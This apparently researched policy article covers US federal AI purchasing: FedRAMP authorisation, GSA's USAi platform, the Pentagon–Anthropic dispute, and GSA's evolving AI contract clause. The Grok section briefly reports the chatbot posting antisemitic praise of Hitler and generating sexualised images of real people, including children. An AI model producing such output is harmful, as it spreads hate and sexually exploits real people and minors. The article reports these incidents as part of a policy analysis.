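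The same gap affects what providers must report later. Under the 2026 rules, a reportable incident is one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, so a model that starts producing racist text has not caused one. Providers have 15 minutes to make a first report of a serious incident on a Class D service, and one business day for a minor incident on a Class A or B service. They must also give 30 business days' notice of changes that bring substantial new security risks. That requirement would not clearly cover a new model that is as secure as the old one but more biased.

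### The faster route for AI

The traditional FedRAMP route, known as Rev5, relies heavily on written documentation and usually requires an agency to sponsor the provider. FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, replaces much of the paperwork with measurable evidence that software can check, and it doesn't require a sponsor. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened 20x beyond its pilot in June 2026, except for Class D, which was still a pilot. Applications for new Rev5 certifications will close on 11 June 2027.

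FedRAMP has given AI chatbots priority for security review since 18 August 2025. To qualify, a service must have business features such as single sign-on, keep customers' data separate, and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. It also needs either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the federal Chief Information Officers Council. FedRAMP (2025) included no criterion for accuracy, bias or safe behaviour. It also required the service to be available through GSA's schedule, so a service had to be on sale to the government before it could get priority.

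ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the priority list. OpenAI planned to finish the Low level by early November 2025, but FedRAMP dates the product's certification to 9 January 2026. OpenAI announced Moderate authorisation in April. This was still much faster than a traditional High authorisation, which the accounting firm Schellman estimates takes a couple of years.

| Company and product | FedRAMP status | Route |
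|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude for Government | High | Separate government service |
| Anthropic: Claude Enterprise | Not authorised, according to Anthropic's 2026 guidance | None |
| Google: Gemini for Government | High; also Low | Rev5 for High, 20x for Low |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Enterprise and API | Moderate | 20x |
| xAI: Grok Enterprise for Government | Seeking High | Rev5, sponsored by the Department of Agriculture |

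OpenAI (2026) maintains that 20x did not force a choice "between speed and rigor". This claim has some merit because automated checks can catch a change that a document written last year would miss. FedRAMP itself complained that its old "continuous monitoring" was little more than periodic vulnerability scans. But 20x is too new for anyone to know whether services that use it have fewer breaches. It can also involve less outside scrutiny. For Gemini's 20x certification, Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* names FedRAMP itself as the independent assessor, whereas a private firm assessed Google's Rev5 services.

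GSA's buying page lists Anthropic's product as Claude Enterprise, but Anthropic advises customers who need FedRAMP to use Claude for Government or to get Claude through an authorised Amazon or Google service. GSA's discount covers both Claude Enterprise and Claude for Government, so an official in a hurry could easily order the wrong one.

The same page still allows providers that are only "in the process of obtaining authorization", a stage that can last for years. FedScoop reported that xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had no authorisation of their own in August 2025, although Anthropic was already offering Claude at the High level through a programme run by the defence software company Palantir.

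### Grok

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Adolf Hitler on X, Musk's social network. xAI apologised and introduced Grok for Government the same month. GSA left Grok out of USAi's launch in August but announced its own deal with xAI in September. Around the end of the year, X users got Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, which caused another scandal.

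In February 2026, a coalition of more than 30 civic and public interest groups wrote to OMB for the third time, urging the government to bar Grok. They cited "racist, antisemitic, conspiratorial, and false content, as well as sexually exploitative outputs", and argued that these failures violated the administration's own requirements for AI. Members of Congress have also raised concerns. The administration says it won't buy models with a political agenda, but Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution said in FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* that Grok "absolutely has that".

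Whitman said in August 2025 that a new GSA safety team was evaluating models, and an official told FedScoop the next month that the agency was "continuously monitoring and conducting safety benchmarks". xAI's models were on USAi by April 2026, so they should have gone through GSA's three evaluations. GSA has not published the scores, the version it tested or its reasons for initially leaving Grok out of USAi. The Wall Street Journal reported early in 2026 that officials at several agencies had warned about Grok's safety and reliability.

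The government version may not behave just like the one on X, because a chatbot's behaviour depends partly on its operator's instructions and filters, which can differ between products. This is a reason to publish tests of the government version, since outsiders otherwise have only the public one to judge by.

A FedRAMP listing that matches xAI's application shows it in process since 10 April 2026, more than six months after GSA announced its Grok deal. It has no authorisations so far. Authorisation would show that Grok's cloud service can protect sensitive data, but it would not resolve the coalition's complaints, which are about what Grok writes. Wirtschafter fears that a High rating would damage public trust in how the government adopts AI.

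Some agencies are using Grok without waiting for the rating. The Department of Health and Human Services, the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management use it to some degree, and an Energy Department laboratory is trying it for research and drafting documents. Wirtschafter says ChatGPT and Claude are far more common among the government technologists she talks to.

### Sensitive data, fewer staff and audits

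Employees might paste personal records or confidential documents into a chatbot, whatever its security rating. USAi's main protection is that vendors can't see what employees enter. Administrators can also use the console to track how staff handle types of data the agency considers sensitive, according to GSA's *Console* page. GSA built some guardrails into the chatbot, but according to FedTech, USAi adds no governance rules beyond those in the models. Each agency has to decide what its staff may enter and enforce that decision.

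The logs help an agency investigate misuse, but they also gather its employees' questions and documents in one place, where administrators can read them. Automatic deletion reduces that risk, but an agency that discovers a problem late may have lost the evidence unless it has saved the records itself.

GSA took on this work with fewer people. More than 2,100 employees had accepted offers to resign by the time USAi launched, according to Washington Technology's *GSA introduces USAi.Gov to streamline AI adoption across government*. GSA also closed 18F, a technology team that had helped agencies build and buy software. GSA Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of GSA's Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the agency's reorganisation, internal controls and cybersecurity among GSA's most serious challenges. The cuts may have weakened AI testing, but this evidence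 does not prove it, and GSA has not said how many people now do that testing.

No public report from the inspector general or GAO appears to document a breach of USAi or a leak of federal data through a model bought under OneGov. That is mildly reassuring, but neither office appears to have published a security audit of USAi. MeriTalk reported that the inspector general's priorities for fiscal 2026 included 18F's closure and whether GSA accurately measures OneGov's savings. GAO recommended that GSA and three other departments require staff to collect and share lessons from their AI purchases, so that each new buyer does not have to rediscover the same problems.

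## Who decides what the government may do with a model it buys?

AI companies publish usage policies that restrict what customers may do with their models. The Trump administration wants to use the models it buys for any lawful purpose. When a company forbids something that the law allows, the contract has to specify whose rule applies. GSA entered this conflict in February 2026, when it removed Anthropic from its buying channels. A week later, it proposed a contract clause that would have put the government's rule ahead of every AI vendor's. GSA restored Anthropic after a court order and has since softened the clause.

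### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later pressed the companies to allow all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models aren't reliable enough for such weapons and that surveillance law hasn't kept up with AI. Agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model could combine those records into a profile of almost anyone. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to do either, and that a contractor should not be able to veto lawful military decisions.

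The Pentagon had the better argument about weapons policy, because most people would want elected governments to set it. Anthropic's case was stronger on surveillance, because "lawful" surveillance includes a good deal that Congress has never seriously considered.

### Removal and restoration

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage government systems. The same day, GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule.

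GSA's administrator, Edward Forst, said the agency stood with the president against "attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security". GSA did not allege that Claude had a security flaw or that Anthropic had broken a GSA contract. Because of the removal, civilian agencies that used Claude to summarise documents lost their usual way of buying it, as did state and local governments that ordered from the schedule.

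Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about the limits it wanted on its technology. The government argued that it was responding to Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations, and that a company with such objections might disable or alter its model during a military operation.

Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She found that the company was likely to prove unlawful retaliation for protected speech, and that the government had given it no proper chance to respond. She also doubted that the supply chain law applied to an American company that had openly disagreed with its customer. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude, but objected to measures that went much further. GSA restored Anthropic to USAi and the schedule on 3 April.

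The ruling was preliminary, so it governed what agencies could do while the case continued. The government appealed. Anthropic had filed a separate challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., over a designation made under a different law. That court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. GSA has kept selling Claude to civilian agencies and agreed to a new discount with Anthropic in October.

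### A clause for every vendor

GSA released its draft AI clause on 6 March, while Anthropic was still off the schedule. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) connects the clause with the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". But GSA dated the text February 2026, so it probably started drafting before the removal.

*Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), GSA's March draft clause, addressed the issue at the centre of the Pentagon dispute in two sentences. One gave the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The other barred the system from refusing to produce output because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The clause would override any conflicting vendor terms.

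The draft's ban on refusals did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A model may refuse a request because its developer trained it to, or because a separate filter blocks the request. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* therefore reads the ban as aimed at filters, but warns that the distinction may be slight in practice. A vendor might have kept its restrictions by training them into the model.

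Agencies could also have agreed with vendors to drop the licence. The draft let an agency and a vendor revise the paragraphs on licensing, data and model changes for a particular order, but not those on political neutrality or American-made AI.

Smaller sellers had a different problem. Baker Botts, a law firm, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have been responsible for its AI supplier's compliance with the whole clause, even though it uses the model under a click-through agreement it cannot negotiate.

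GSA had planned to add the clause to schedule contracts that spring. It postponed the change and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

### From the March draft to the October clause

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), and took comments until 3 August. It then issued the clause as a class deviation, effective 19 October, and also let contracting officers add it to existing contracts. GSA was to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

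| Subject | 6 March draft | 17 June draft | Deviation effective 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities; vendors disclose all AI they use to perform the contract | Contracts under which a large language model processes government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data; contractors' internal tools generally exempt |
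| Vendor limits on use | Licence for any lawful government purpose; no refusals under vendors' discretionary policies | Narrower licence; guardrail terms dropped | Clause overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service |
| Government data | Government owns inputs, outputs and custom work; vendors may not train models on them | Still covers all inputs and outputs | Excludes vendors' background data; vendors delete government data and custom models when the contract closes |
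| Foreign AI | Banned, including foreign components | Screening based on the risk of foreign ownership | Foreign-control terms remain; prime contractors need not pass them down for fully open models or open-source components |
| Suppliers | Prime contractor responsible for every AI provider it uses | Duties for four types of company in the supply chain | Duties pass down to subcontractors that handle government data |
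| Political neutrality | Vendors make "commercial efforts" to follow "Unbiased AI Principles" | Stricter duty of neutrality | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity; most references to the principles removed |
| Suspension and termination | Suspension until the vendor fixes performance problems; vendor liable for decommissioning costs if it breaches the principles | Suspension on the same terms; vendor gets notice and a chance to fix a breach before termination | Suspension at any time; liability for decommissioning capped at 25% of the order |

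The row on vendor limits matters most to the dispute with Anthropic. In June, GSA retreated from its March position by narrowing the licence. It also dropped terms on guardrails, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the October clause in detail but mentions neither a licence for any lawful purpose nor a ban on refusals.

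The October clause still takes precedence over any conflicting vendor policy, terms of service or click-through agreement, so a vendor's usage policy can restrict an agency only in ways the clause permits. An agency and a vendor that disagree about a sensitive use would be wise to settle it in the order itself before work starts.

The March draft let vendors keep technical records, such as token counts, unless they contained "government usage context", but it did not define the phrase. The October clause defines it as information that exists because the government used the model and that reveals, alone or combined with other information, how the government works or what it is doing in private. For example, a sudden rise in one office's late-night queries might suggest that it was preparing an operation, even if nobody could read the queries.

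Some protections don't depend on GSA's wording. The March draft banned training on government data and required vendors to let agencies export conversations, documents and knowledge bases in open formats. OMB's purchasing memo, M-25-22, separately covers training and portability.

### "Woke AI" and the test of neutrality

The clause's political terms come from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed in July 2025. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under the first, "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity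 and inclusion.

OMB put the order into practice in December 2025 with memo M-26-04. It told agencies to write the principles into contracts for language models and to collect basic documents from vendors. These include a usage policy and a model or system card, which describes how a model works and how its developer tested it. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. GSA released its first draft clause five days before that deadline.

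GSA's March draft copied both principles closely but left out the order's exception, which allows developers to build in partisan judgments if a user asks for them or can readily see them. The draft barred vendors from intentionally encoding any such judgments in a model's output. A vendor that breached the principles could have lost its contract and had to pay reasonable costs for removing its system.

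The second principle has no agreed test. People disagree about whether a given answer on immigration or policing is neutral, and a vendor can't easily prove that its model has no slant. When GSA removed most of this language, procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman responded "Hallelujah" and told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the change reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

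The October clause instead calls for vendors to make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. This is essentially the order's first principle. The second principle remains in weaker forms. On request, vendors must still supply documentation and testing methods tied to the principles, and the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

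Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but worries about that phrase. She told Will that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people", and that officials could use it to exclude vendors whose output they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, considers the final text much less open to political abuse than the drafts, but thinks an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor".

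GSA's new suspension power makes their worry more plausible. In June the government could suspend a model until the vendor had fixed its performance problems, but now it can suspend one at any time. A vendor therefore has fewer political rules to break but less protection if officials decide to stop using its model. Lin's ruling offers vendors some protection against punishment for their speech, but few companies will want to rely on a remedy that requires suing their customer.

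### What companies objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Companies mostly objected to its reach. As Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explained in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, the draft applied throughout the supply chain, including to firms that might have no contract with the seller.

This was especially awkward for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer may not know that a federal contractor is using its model, and it has no contract through which to accept new duties. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, called these obligations unworkable for open-weight developers. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

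GSA largely adopted that approach. In October it narrowed the duties passed down the supply chain so that they apply only to subcontractors that handle government data. It conceded less on its foreign-control requirements. Prime contractors do not have to pass these down for a "fully open" model, but a model qualifies only if its developer has published the architecture, weights, code and training data. Most well-known "open" models, including Meta's Llama, are released without their training data, so the exception covers few of the models that agencies are likely to want.

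The other main complaint was the burden the clause would impose. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected to the draft's unclear scope and its departures from ordinary commercial practice. The group feared these would discourage companies from selling to the government. PSC asked GSA to phase the clause in. BSA, a software trade group, warned that agencies could lose access to AI they already use, and asked GSA to accept existing FedRAMP security authorisations instead of creating overlapping rules. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the clause.

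GSA said its revisions would reduce duplicated compliance work, clarify definitions and make the clause more workable for commercial sellers. The exemption for most internal tools probably cut costs the most, because a contractor can now use a chatbot for its own paperwork without bringing the chatbot's developer under federal terms. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, still sees "several areas" that could keep companies out of the market.

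Palantir's demand looks excessive given how much GSA changed. The warnings about lost access are harder to judge, because the clause has been in force only since October and GSA has not reported how many vendors have refused it.

### Can purchasing make AI safer?

Governments can sometimes raise an industry's standards without passing a law, by buying only products that meet higher ones. GSA's clause contains several terms that could work this way for AI, but none sets a minimum level of safety.

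The right to run tests is the most promising. The government may run its own automated benchmarks on a model as deployed for its users, and the vendor must make best efforts to provide the tools. A test of the underlying model alone could miss problems that employees would encounter. GSA's March draft also let the government keep its benchmarks secret, which makes it harder for a vendor to train a model to pass them but also harder to challenge an unfair result.

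If a change to a model materially reduces safety guardrails, increases bias or makes answers less truthful, the vendor must also tell the government within seven days of identifying the problem. The vendor must explain the change, its purpose, how it evaluated the change and what harm it found. An agency that uses the model to answer questions about benefits, for example, could then repeat its tests or pause the service.

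The reporting deadline starts only when the vendor identifies the problem, which may be well after the change reaches users. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that the notice is therefore a report after the fact, not an advance warning. The vendor may also weaken the safeguards without the government's permission, as long as it reports the change.

When a vendor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let agencies use the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days for a major version, or 15 for a minor one. If another company controls the old model's retirement, the seller must instead pass on notice of it within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement. Since agencies buy Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok largely through resellers, this exception could apply to the models they use most.

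Documentation requirements may do less to raise standards. The March draft let the government request system cards, testing methods and known limitations, but only from "existing commercial documentation", so a vendor that had never tested for a particular danger would have had nothing to hand over. The October clause does require AI agents to provide an audit trail of their actions, sources and routing between models, which could help an agency work out why an agent sent the wrong letter or deleted a file. But the trail covers only what the system records, and the clause states that the trail is not a faithful account of the model's reasoning.

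Even so, GSA has partly restored the term on disclosing serious AI incidents that OMB dropped in 2025. GSA's clause now requires contractors to report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. This requirement is narrower than the old term, because a model could cause harm without its vendor breaking the contract.

A vendor that dislikes the terms can decline to sell. Anthropic was prepared to lose a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million over two restrictions, so another company might well give up a smaller agency's business to avoid disclosing its tests. Vendors can also build a separate government product, as Anthropic has with Claude for Government, without changing the version everyone else uses. Federal terms would spread further if private customers copied them, as Zava advises companies to do when they renew their AI contracts. Zava warns, however, that these companies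 may not have GSA's bargaining power.

The government may also use its bargaining power to weaken safeguards. In a March draft, GSA asked vendors to report any loosening of their guardrails but also tried to stop them from enforcing their own policies on refusals. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions that the company considered essential to safety. Whether the government's influence as a buyer makes models safer depends on what officials ask for.
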